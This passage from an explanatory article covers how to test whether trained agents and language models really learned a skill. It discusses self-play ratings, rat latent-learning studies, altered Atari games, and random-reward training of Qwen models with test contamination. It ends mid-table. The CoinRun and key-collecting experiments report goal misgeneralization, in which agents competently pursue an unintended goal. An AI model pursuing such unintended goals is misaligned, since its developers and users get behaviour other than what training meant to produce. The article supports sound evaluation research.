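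Baker and colleagues also ran the tests on agents saved in each of the six phases. In the lock-and-return test, the agents improved with every phase, and those from the last did 20 percent better than those from the first. In object counting, agents from the first phase did best. In the construction tests, agents from the first phase, before any had used tools, did about as well as later ones. So the new strategies in the game came with better memory and navigation, but no clear improvement in construction.

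### Self-play in 2025 and 2026

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, often including old ones. Much recent work still measures progress against these copies. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), for instance, tracked training by how often the latest network beat a pool of its predecessors.

In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained two simulated humanoid robots to play tag, using one network for both the pursuer and the evader. The network's Elo rating against its past versions rose sharply over the first 5,000 or so training rounds, then stayed near 1,200 until training ended after about 40,000 rounds. But win rates between checkpoints showed that the network was still changing. At about round 19,000 it became better at catching earlier evaders, and from about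 round 39,000 it became better at escaping earlier pursuers.

Hogg and colleagues interpret this as the two roles trading advantages. Because the rating combines games in both roles, an improvement in one can cancel a decline in the other. Separate ratings for pursuing and evading would help show whether that happened. They did only one training run, and the network played no outside opponents, so the experiment can't show whether the network became better at tag in general.

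*ShuttleArena* (2026) used a similar table for simulated badminton, with 200 rallies per pairing. Later players usually beat earlier ones, but a player that did well against recent opponents could still be vulnerable to an older style. *CATArena* (2025) applied the idea to language models that write game-playing programs over several rounds. It scored each program against every model's programs from all rounds, then measured how fast a model's score rose from one round to the next. Since every program faces the same opponents, a model can't appear to improve just because its rivals wrote weaker programs in one round.

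An outside opponent of fixed strength gives a more direct comparison. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested three late checkpoints of a chess program against Stockfish 13, with 100 games for each result.

| Checkpoint | Score with 64 searches per move | Score with 400 searches per move |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 31.0% | 51.5% |
| 960 | 31.5% | 52.0% |
| 1020 | 33.0% | 44.0% |

The program's scores improve slightly in one column and get worse in the other, but both changes could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points if the games were independent. The columns shouldn't be compared directly either, because Stockfish also had twice as much search in the second.

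Human players can also serve as outside opponents. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analysed 1,069 games between its agent and people in an online strategy game. It estimated that the agent would win half its games against a player rated 132, with a 95 percent interval of 120 to 151. The games against opponents rated 90 or above, taken alone, gave an estimate of 123 and a wider interval of 108 to 217. So even hundreds of games against fairly strong players can leave an agent's level uncertain.

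*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The opponents were programs written by people. Programs that had evolved against a single opponent could collectively defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them defeated only about 28 percent.

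When Kumar and colleagues evolved each new program against all its predecessors, later programs did better against human-written ones, which they had never met in training. Nolfi and Floreano sometimes found the opposite with their robots. Training against past opponents can lead to global progress in one game but not in another, which is a good reason to test agents against opponents they didn't train with.

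Elo ratings from different experiments are hard to compare even when they use the same scale. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that ratings depend on how the tournament is set up, and presents its own ratings only as supplementary information.

Win rates are also unreliable when they come from too few games. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), scores from three games per opponent had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with scores from 20 to 40 games. With so few games in each square, luck alone could produce a tartan pattern in a CIAO plot.

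## What a failure or a success after removal can mean

In our earlier example, the June checkpoint caught 2.4 deer a day once the berries were gone. Suppose it had caught none in 200 days. The developer's claim would then be false, but the developer and a critic would probably argue about whether the agent can hunt at all, and a score of zero doesn't settle that.

### Why an agent might catch nothing

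The simplest explanation for a failure is that the agent never learned to hunt. To check, the tester can start the agent a few steps from a deer, with no berries in view, at several hundred spots in the ordinary forest. An agent with even part of the skill should strike the deer more often than a random agent. If it walks past the deer nearly every time, and then learns to hunt no faster than a new agent in an adaptation test, there is little reason to think it has the skill.

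Alternatively, the unfamiliar forest may have confused the agent. Removing the flowers instead, as described earlier, is one way to check, but it is often more informative to remove the bushes in stages. Here are some invented results:

| Bushes left | Berries picked per day | Deer caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

This agent hunts more as berries become scarcer and stops only when the last bush is gone, so it can evidently hunt, at least while a few bushes remain. An agent that had never learned to hunt would catch almost nothing at any stage.

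An agent that used the bushes as landmarks could also produce the same table. If deer come to the bushes to feed, the agent may have learned to walk to the nearest bush and look around. To tell these explanations apart, the tester can put all the bushes back, but in places where deer never go. If the bare forest had confused the agent, it should now hunt again. If it was using the bushes to find deer, it will look for them in the wrong places.

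The agent may also have no reason to hunt. Changing a reward doesn't affect a frozen policy, but the policy may depend on something else that the tester has changed. Suppose the agent learned to hunt only when its energy is low. If the tester removes the berries and tops up the agent's energy to stop it from starving, its energy never drops low enough for it to hunt. Running the test again with less energy would reveal this.

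### Rats in a maze without food

The best-known evidence that poor performance can hide learning comes from a rat experiment that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats* (1930). They put hungry rats in a difficult maze once a day for 17 days and counted their wrong turns. The rats were split into three groups, which differed only in when they found food at the end of the maze.

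| Group | Days 1–10 | Days 11–17 | Wrong turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | Food | Food | Fell steadily |
| Never fed | No food | No food | Fell slightly |
| Fed late | No food | Food | Fell slightly, then sharply on day 12 |

The late-fed rats first found food after finishing the maze on day 11, so it could not affect their runs until day 12. Macmillan's textbook figure *Latent learning of a maze* shows that on day 12 they did as well as the rats that had been getting food all along. They seem to have made even fewer errors for the rest of the experiment, according to the caption of another Macmillan figure, *Latent Learning*.

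If rats could learn only when they received food, the late-fed group should have started learning on day 11 and then improved at about the pace of the always-fed group in its first few days, as Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*. Instead, the late-fed group caught up after a single meal. The never-fed group is a necessary control. Its errors did not drop in the same way, so an eleventh day of practice can't explain the improvement.

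Tolman called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it. A tester who compared the groups on day 10 would have concluded that the unfed rats had learned little about the maze. To find out what they had learned, the tester needed to give them a reason to reach the end quickly and then look at their next run. A result from a week later would have been less convincing, because by then the rats could have learned the route from scratch.

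Ormrod also describes an experiment by Elliott in which the reward got worse. One group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which rats love, and another for sunflower seeds, which they like much less. The first group ran faster until Elliott switched it to sunflower seeds on the tenth day. It then became slower than the group that had always run for seeds. Both groups now had the same maze and the same food, so the slower group was reacting to the change. An agent that has lost an easy reward could likewise do worse for a while than one that never had it, even if it is more skilled. If its performance returns on the first attempt after the tester restores the old reward, it probably had the skill all along.

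### What the rats do not prove

Many textbooks draw a stronger conclusion from Tolman and Honzik's experiment. In *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed how 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 treat latent learning. He objects to the claim that these experiments showed unequivocally that learning doesn't require reinforcement (a consequence, such as food, that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did). He also rejects the claims that behavioural theories can't account for the results and that the only explanation is Tolman's *cognitive map*, a sort of internal plan of the maze.

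The never-fed rats also improved a little, which is a reason to take Jensen's objection seriously. *Tell me why*, a review of research on episodic memory, attributes this improvement to getting out of the maze, which was itself a small reward. If so, the late-fed rats had been receiving a weak reward for ten days, which may have been enough for them to learn the route but not to make them hurry. Food would then have given them a better reason to use what they knew. This account fits the sharp drop on day 12 about as well as the idea that they had learned with no reward at all.

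On either account, the rats knew more on day 10 than their errors suggested, which is what matters for designing a removal test. The dispute over reinforcement also suggests that removing the obvious reward may leave smaller ones behind. For example, if the simulated day ends early when the forest agent reaches the edge of the map, and the simulator gives a small penalty for every step, then leaving the forest is rewarding because it avoids further penalties.

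What Tolman meant by a map is disputed as well. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that it was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and that later psychologists misread it as a claim about representations in the animal's head. The rats' errors can't show whether they had a map in their heads, because in a maze with one fixed route, a rat would make the same turns whether it used a picture of the whole maze or a separate memory of what to do at each junction.

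How much an animal learns about a maze before any reward appears also depends on what it does in the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which one group of rats explored a maze for five days without reward, ending each trial at the place where the reward would later be. Other groups only got used to being confined, without exploring the maze. The type of exposure significantly affected how the rats learned once there was a reward. An adaptation test in the forest could add a similar control, an agent that has walked around the forest for as long as the June checkpoint but has never been rewarded for a deer. If this agent learns to hunt as quickly as the checkpoint, the checkpoint's head start came from knowing the forest.

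### When the test itself weakens the behaviour

Tolman and Honzik could not switch off learning in their rats, so removing a reward creates the opposite problem, which psychologists call *extinction*. A learned response fades when the outcome that used to follow it stops coming, so a rat that runs well at the start of a long test without food may have given up by the end. If the tester reports only the average, the rat will seem to have lacked a skill that it stopped using during the test.

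An animal doesn't have to repeat the response for this to happen. *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols* reports an experiment with rats that had learned to go to a particular place in a plus-shaped maze for food. Some then ran to the place and found it empty. Others went through *latent extinction*, in which the experimenter puts the rat in the empty place. In later trials without food, both groups were slower than rats with neither experience and persisted less in going to the old place.

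The tester can prevent extinction in an artificial agent by freezing it so that it doesn't learn during the test. If that isn't possible, the tester can keep the test short, report the first few attempts separately, and return the agent to its saved state before each new attempt. A steady decline from a good start suggests extinction, because an agent that lacks the skill should do badly from the first attempt.

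Animal researchers also use tests without reward to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food pellets or just out of habit. They make the pellets unpleasant to the rat, then see whether it stops pressing when no pellets are delivered. If each press still delivered a pellet, even a rat pressing out of habit might stop, because it would learn during the test that pressing now produces something unpleasant.

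Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, avoided this by delivering no pellets in the test. Their rats first pressed a lever to earn one type of pellet and received a second type whether or not they pressed. The researchers then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they had eaten one of the two types, so that they came to dislike it. They then returned the lever for the test.

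Rats pressed the lever less if they had learned to dislike the pellets they used to earn than if they had learned to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill, and pressing no longer produced pellets for either, so illness and extinction should have affected them about equally. The difference shows that the rats had combined what they had learned separately about which pellet the lever produced and which pellet made them ill. Psychologists call this an *outcome-devaluation* experiment. Adams later found that rats with much more practice could keep pressing for pellets they no longer wanted, which researchers usually take as a sign of habit.

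The frozen forest agent, which keeps picking berries after they have become worthless, behaves like the rats that had a lot of practice. An agent that plans ahead using a separate estimate of each object's value could respond differently. The tester could lower the berries' value in that estimate, change nothing else, and see whether the agent switches to deer without further training.

### Easier games that agents fail

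Failure on an altered task is easiest to dismiss when the alteration made the task harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* tried to avoid this problem by altering Atari games in ways that made them easier or left them about as hard. The researchers didn't have the games' source code, so they overwrote values in the console's memory while a game was running. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, they lined up the drifting blocks of ice and held them still.

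Their altered version of Pong stops agents from relying on the opponent's paddle, which they can otherwise watch instead of the ball. The opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. This makes no difference to a player who watches the ball, but the agents did worse. Pictures of which parts of the screen influence the agent's choices had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

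For 15 games, the researchers compared agents with people who were not professional players. People's scores rose on 13 of the altered games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze. IMPALA, which held up best among the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half of its performance on ten of the 15. (It was so good at the original games that its average over the study's wider set of variations was still above the level of expert players.)

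The comparison slightly favors the people, because the agents were frozen while the people could learn during their 15 minutes on the altered game. The people also played the altered game last, after 25 to 30 minutes of the original, so some of their improvement may be due to practice. We could make the comparison fairer by scoring only the people's first minute, or by letting the agents train briefly on the altered games. Either fix would probably narrow the gap without closing it, since several of the alterations to the games leave a person with almost nothing new to learn.

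The study also helps separate two causes of failure. Some of its agents were given the objects on the screen and properties such as their positions, instead of the raw picture. Changing colours hardly affected these agents, but most of them still did much worse when the gameplay changed. An unfamiliar appearance can therefore explain some failures of the agents that used the raw picture, but not why agents that correctly locate every object still choose the wrong actions.

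### A missing skill or a narrow one

The researchers conclude that the agents select "the right actions for the wrong reasons". We could also say that the agents have a narrow skill, since the Pong agents reliably return the ball as long as the opponent behaves in the usual way. Whether this counts as "being able to play Pong" depends on what the developer claimed. The altered game disproves the claim that the agent had learned to track a moving ball, but it is irrelevant if the developer claimed only that the agent beats the standard opponent.

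To find out how narrow a skill is, the tester has to vary the conditions one at a time and see where the skill fails. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, did this with their own version of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Earlier researchers had been impressed that agents seemed to dig a tunnel through the wall, which let the ball bounce around above it and clear many bricks quickly.

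For each brick in the wall, Tosch and colleagues removed all the others in its column and recorded how long a trained agent took to hit the last one and complete the tunnel. An agent that was trying to make tunnels should aim for the remaining brick wherever it is. This agent cleared a column near the centre very quickly and a few other bricks fairly quickly, but took much longer to hit the rest. It hit the ball to predictable places regardless of how the bricks were arranged. The tunnels in normal games may have appeared because the agent kept sending the ball to the same places.

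The same agent was much more flexible at returning the ball. When Tosch and colleagues launched it in 72 different directions, the agent handled most of them, including some it may never have encountered in training. It always scored zero when the ball started out moving horizontally, but no player could have scored then, because the ball bounces between the side walls forever. The agent could return the ball fairly broadly but showed little sign of being able to aim it, and an average score over all these tests would have hidden that difference.

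### Websites that change

An agent can also fail a test because it lacks some other skill that the change happens to require. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) studied language-model agents that save procedures from earlier tasks on a website and reuse them later. Its 355 tasks came from three self-hosted systems: GitLab for software projects, Magento for online shops and WordPress for publishing. Each task kept the same goal and success criteria while the site changed.

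The changed site used another version of the same system or a different theme, so menus and pages could be in different places. On both the original and changed sites, Chen and colleagues also rearranged the page's layout and underlying code, or added pop-up windows that blocked the agent's clicks. They checked by hand that every task could still be completed in all six conditions. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents using ASI, a method that saves procedures as small programs.

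| Condition | Original site | Changed site |
|---|---|---|
| No further change | 53.65 | 41.84 |
| Rearranged layout and code | 48.80 | 33.19 |
| Pop-ups | 24.43 | 15.79 |

Moving to the changed site lowered success by about 12 percentage points, and adding pop-ups there lowered it by another 26. Pop-ups alone lowered success by 29 points on the site where the agent had learned its skills, so the combined drop doesn't show that the saved skills are useless on a changed site. An agent that can't get past a pop-up will fail to publish a WordPress post even if it knows every step of publishing one.

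The agents also rarely used their saved skills. On the original site, they averaged 0.18 skill calls per task, so at least 82 percent of tasks involved none. On the changed site with pop-ups, the average was 0.05, so at least 95 percent involved none. Most of the drop in success rate from 53.65 to 15.79 percent must therefore have occurred on tasks where the agent worked step by step without a saved skill. Running the same language models with an empty skill library in all six conditions would show what the skills contribute. If their success fell by about as much, the pop-ups would be a problem for the models in general.

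When the agents called a skill, it failed 10 percent of the time on the original site and 36 percent of the time on the changed site with pop-ups. The skills became less reliable, but the agents used them in too few tasks for this to explain most of the loss.

Chen and colleagues then tested whether part of the loss came from choosing the wrong action. They froze the library that ASI had built and added a step in which the agent compared possible actions by checking which ones would work on the current page. With GPT-5 mini, this raised success on the original site with pop-ups from 26.68 to 33.23 percent, and on the changed site with pop-ups from 17.75 to 19.99 percent. The agent had learned nothing new, so it could already do somewhat more than its first scores showed. Still, the improved agent's success rate on the original site without pop-ups was 56.67 percent, so choosing better actions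 recovered only a small part of the loss caused by the pop-ups.

### When the agent succeeds

A good score without the easy rewards needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the June checkpoint earns 12 points a day in the forest without berries. It might be getting some of those points from another easy reward the tester overlooked, such as mushrooms, or deer too sick to run away. The earlier checks for easy rewards, such as watching a sample of catches and running a random agent, also help here.

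The agent may also have been able to hunt before the training that supposedly taught it to. Running a copy saved before any training in this forest would show whether it could. This matters most for language models, which have learned a great deal before the training under test begins.

The agent may instead have learned to hunt during the test. Catches that start at zero and rise over the 200 days would suggest this. Keeping the agent's neural network fixed may not prevent this learning if the agent also has a memory. An agent that keeps notes or otherwise carries information from one day to the next could discover on day 3 where the deer sleep and use this from day 4 onwards. The tester can clear the memory before each day and see whether the agent still catches as many.

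Even an agent that already had the skill may be using it to pursue a different goal from the one the tester assumes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

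The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to the new situation but it pursues an unintended goal. In the original levels, an agent that went for the coin and one that headed for the end would have earned the same reward, so training scores could not have distinguished them. When the researchers moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to collect it.

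If a tester had deleted the coin instead and counted how often the agent reached the end, the agent would probably have done well. That would have shown that it could get through a level, but a tester who concluded that it was looking for coins would have been wrong. A tester who moved the coin and counted only coins might have wrongly decided that the agent couldn't cope with the new levels.

In another of their experiments, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. It trained in mazes with more chests than keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with many keys and few chests, it went on collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, though they were useful only for opening chests.

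These agents were small and each was trained for a single game, so the experiments show that an agent can skillfully pursue the wrong goal, but not how often this happens. The forest agent could have a similar problem. If deer were the only moving things in its training forest, it may have learned to chase anything that moves. In that case, it would pass a test without berries but would also chase a rolling log or a dog.

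To find out, the tester has to separate things that always went together in training. In CoinRun, this means putting the coin somewhere other than the end of the level. In the forest, it means adding some deer that stand still and some harmless objects that move.

The table below lists the main results a tester might see in the forest without berries. Several causes can be true at once, so the next test may rule out only one.

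| Result | Possible cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores deer even when it starts next to one | It has not learned to hunt | Let it practise, and compare it with a new agent |
| It hunts with a few bushes left but not with none | The bare forest confuses it, or it uses bushes to find deer | Put the bushes where deer never go |
| It catches nothing while the tester keeps its energy high | It has no reason to hunt | Lower its energy |
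| It hunts well at first, then stops | It is still learning, and the behaviour is fading | Freeze it, or score only the first attempts |
| It fails only when the altered forest has a new obstacle | It lacks the skill of getting past the obstacle | Test it on the obstacle alone |
| A random agent also scores well | Easy rewards remain | Log every reward and watch some catches |
| The copy from before training hunts just as well | It could already hunt | Look for a gain on harder prey |
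| Its catches rise from zero during the test | It is learning to hunt in the test | Freeze it and clear its memory each day |
| It catches deer but also chases other moving things | It pursues movement | Add deer that stand still |

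## Training language models on random rewards

After training, a language model may score higher on a mathematics test because it has learned some mathematics, or because the training drew out an ability that it already had but seldom used. A frozen test can't always distinguish these explanations, because in both cases the new checkpoint solves more problems than the old one. Researchers have therefore repeated the training with rewards assigned at random to see how much of the gain remains.

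### From correct answers to coin tosses

In the usual method, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to each question. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A common algorithm, GRPO, then calculates an *advantage* for each answer:

A = (*r* − *r̄*)/*s*

where *r* is the answer's reward, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. As in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment, training then favours the answers that did better than average, which are those with a positive advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

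In the control, a coin toss decides each reward. The questions, the number of answers and the number of updates stay the same, but correct and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero.

The equivalent in the forest would be to give the agent 5 points at random moments during training, whatever it is doing. This removes the connection between the reward and the agent's behaviour, but unlike removing the berries, it doesn't take away a source of reward, so the agent may earn as much as before. If the agent still became a better hunter, the reason couldn't be that catching deer earned points.

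In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. The table shows how much its score rose with different rewards after 300 training steps.

| Which answers earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
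| Answers that matched the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Answers that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Answers chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Answers with the final result in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether each answer had a 70 percent or a 0.1 percent chance of a random reward. Its score stayed the same only when no answer was ever rewarded.

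Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse when trained on random rewards. Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods that use little or no information about correct answers. Both methods improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. A developer who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily have credited it with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

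Random rewards don't help every Qwen model either. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, explain why one would expect no gain at all. If wrong answers earn a reward with probability ρ⁺ and correct ones miss it with probability ρ⁻, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is one minus the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so for a fair coin J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for some questions. With 40 percent reversed, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 percent on MATH-500, close to the 75.85 percent it reached with none reversed. It learned nothing when half were reversed.

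### Python that nobody runs

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had and that random rewards might strengthen. They found that before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself, often accurately. Its answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time when they contained code and 28.0 percent when they did not. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6 percent of its answers contained code.

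If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same while the share of answers with code rose to 95.6 percent, the overall score would have risen from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent. By this estimate, the habit explains roughly half of the actual gain.

The researchers also tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Its score rose to 64.4 percent. The same sentence cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent, so the habit helps only a model that is good at it.

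They then rewarded answers only if they contained no Python and met one of the other conditions. The reward for boxed results stopped helping, as expected. But the reward for particular wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before, so the model must have had other useful behaviors. Avoiding repetition may be one of them, since rewarding answers that didn't repeat the same text more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

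### Can a coin toss favour old habits?

Random rewards should strengthen a habit as often as they weaken it, so this explanation only works if something else makes the model drift towards what it already does. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far training can change the probability of each token. With their settings, GRPO stops pushing a probability once it has moved more than 20 percent from its earlier value. A token with a probability of 2 percent reaches the upper limit at 2.4 percent, but a token at 85 percent can never reach its limit, which would be 102 percent. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

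Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some individual runs still improved a lot. The February 2026 revision presents clipping as the explanation, which an earlier version had offered as a hypothesis.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

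That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs. With random rewards, the ordinary part of the update averages out to zero, so a much smaller push that always favours likely tokens could still add up over hundreds of steps. The runs conflict, though, and training without clipping is too erratic for a handful of them to resolve the disagreement.

### Problems the model had seen before

MATH-500 may have been a poor test for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.60 percent of cases, against 3.80 percent for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model reconstructed any.

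This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test problems were in the model's earlier training data. Wu and colleagues think the random rewards helped the model retrieve answers it had memorized.

Results from the AIME competition fit this explanation. Given 60 percent of each problem's text, the model could reconstruct 20 percent of the 2024 problems but none from 2025. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised its score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the model's training data ended, faulty rewards produced little of the gain they had before, and correct rewards had a clear advantage. But each year has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two mean little.

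Wu and colleagues built a larger clean test from generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's earlier training data. In separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, while reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

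They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. However, their arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in requiring long calculations with decimals, where the model's existing methods may be less useful. The absence of a gain there shows that random rewards don't improve mathematics in general, but it doesn't show that the model had memorized every extra problem it solved on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues note that the model stays accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it couldn't do by simply recalling the answers.

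### A strong model, or a bad prompt

Chen and colleagues think random rewards help models that are already strong on the training questions. They used random rewards to train a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model. Without clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but training broke down around step 150 and the score fell sharply. The model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen-Math model, which may also have seen the test problems, gained less. When trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no real progress, while two stronger models improved.

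So the effect also occurs outside Qwen, and contamination alone isn't enough to produce it. But the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because both the original Llama and the model it learned from show signs of having MATH-500 in their training data.

The mathematical argument is also incomplete. If *c* of *G* answers are correct, correct rewards give those answers a total push of *c*(1 − *c*/*G*), before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards reduce this push by an average of *c*(*G* − *c*)/*G*. With 16 answers, the average reduction is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are.

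But the two formulas are equal, so on average random rewards remove the entire push towards correct answers, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. This smaller loss can explain why its training is smoother, but not why its score goes up.

Part of the gain may come from a low starting score. When Shao and colleagues replaced the untrained model's usual instructions with meaningless placeholder text in Latin, its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4 to 68.8 percent, close to the 70.8 percent it reached after training with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which formats a question as part of a conversation, lowered the untrained model's score considerably. They attribute much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 to the model adapting to the template.

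Format can explain only part of this. The checking program could read 78.9 percent of the answers with the usual instructions and 84.1 percent with the Latin text. If it counted unreadable answers as wrong, the share of readable answers that were correct rose from 63 to 82 percent. The Latin text must have changed how the model solved the problems as well as how it presented its results.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many studies of this kind start from baselines that are too low. They argue that if training is supposed to improve reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a few worked examples in its prompt. By the same logic, a tester should use practice problems to choose a good prompt for each checkpoint before comparing the checkpoints on the test.

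These explanations are compatible, and different ones may apply to different models. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

### Random rewards as a probe

A proposal from September 2026 turns the puzzle into a measuring method. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, suggest using training with random rewards to find out what a model can already nearly do. They define a checkpoint's *reachability* as the highest average score it can reach with a given amount of training of a permitted kind. Their probe measures the average gain from random rewards:

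Δ = (average score after training) − (score before)

The checkpoint could gain at least this much without feedback about which answers are correct, and another method might improve it more.

The probe is appealing because its rewards can't teach the task. Mao and colleagues prove this by imagining that the answer key is swapped for a different one. If the coin tosses and other random choices stay the same, the model writes the same answers, gets the same rewards and changes in the same way at every step, so no information from the key can have reached it.

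The researchers applied the probe to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. An early checkpoint gained 0.4 points on average with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones. By the end of pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns mostly from web pages, the starting score was 2.5 percent, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points while random ones raised it by 4.3. Soon after the next phase began, on more carefully selected data, the starting score was 13.5 percent, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

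Since nobody had published these problems before, memorized answers can't explain the last gain. Two further experiments narrow down the cause.

In the first, the researchers saved a set of answers and random rewards and trained two checkpoints on that same set, one from the end of pre-training and the other from early in the next phase, mid-training. They repeated this 16 times with answers from each checkpoint.

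| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Score before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pre-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pre-training checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

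The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that the extra gain depends on something in the checkpoint itself, since differences in how many correct answers happened to be rewarded can't explain it.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, every recorded score stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. A model can't learn to solve problems from a string of random tokens, so the training must have made it more likely to use an ability it already had.

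The probe is far from reliable, though. Of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points, four ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent. The other four must have averaged between 8 and 17 percent, close to where they started. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. It seems unlikely that the model gained and lost abilities that quickly.

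Many of the striking figures also come from the best run. Picking that run requires the answer key, so the proof no longer applies to those figures. It still applies to the average across runs.

Mao and colleagues found broadly similar patterns on programming and lookup tasks and in two other models, though one of those models never gained much from random rewards. They say they don't know the mechanism. The model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers, and they suggest checking whether it can also answer the same question in different words.

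### Why 7.7 points is not the amount learned

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points from training with correct rewards and 21.4 from training with random ones. Treating the 7.7-point difference as learning assumes that training with correct rewards draws out the same existing abilities as training with random rewards, and then adds new ones.

Suppose that random rewards raise a model's score by 20 points and correct rewards raise it by 28. The second gain could be made up in any of these ways:

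| Drawn out by correct rewards | Newly learned | Total gain | Total minus random-reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 8 |
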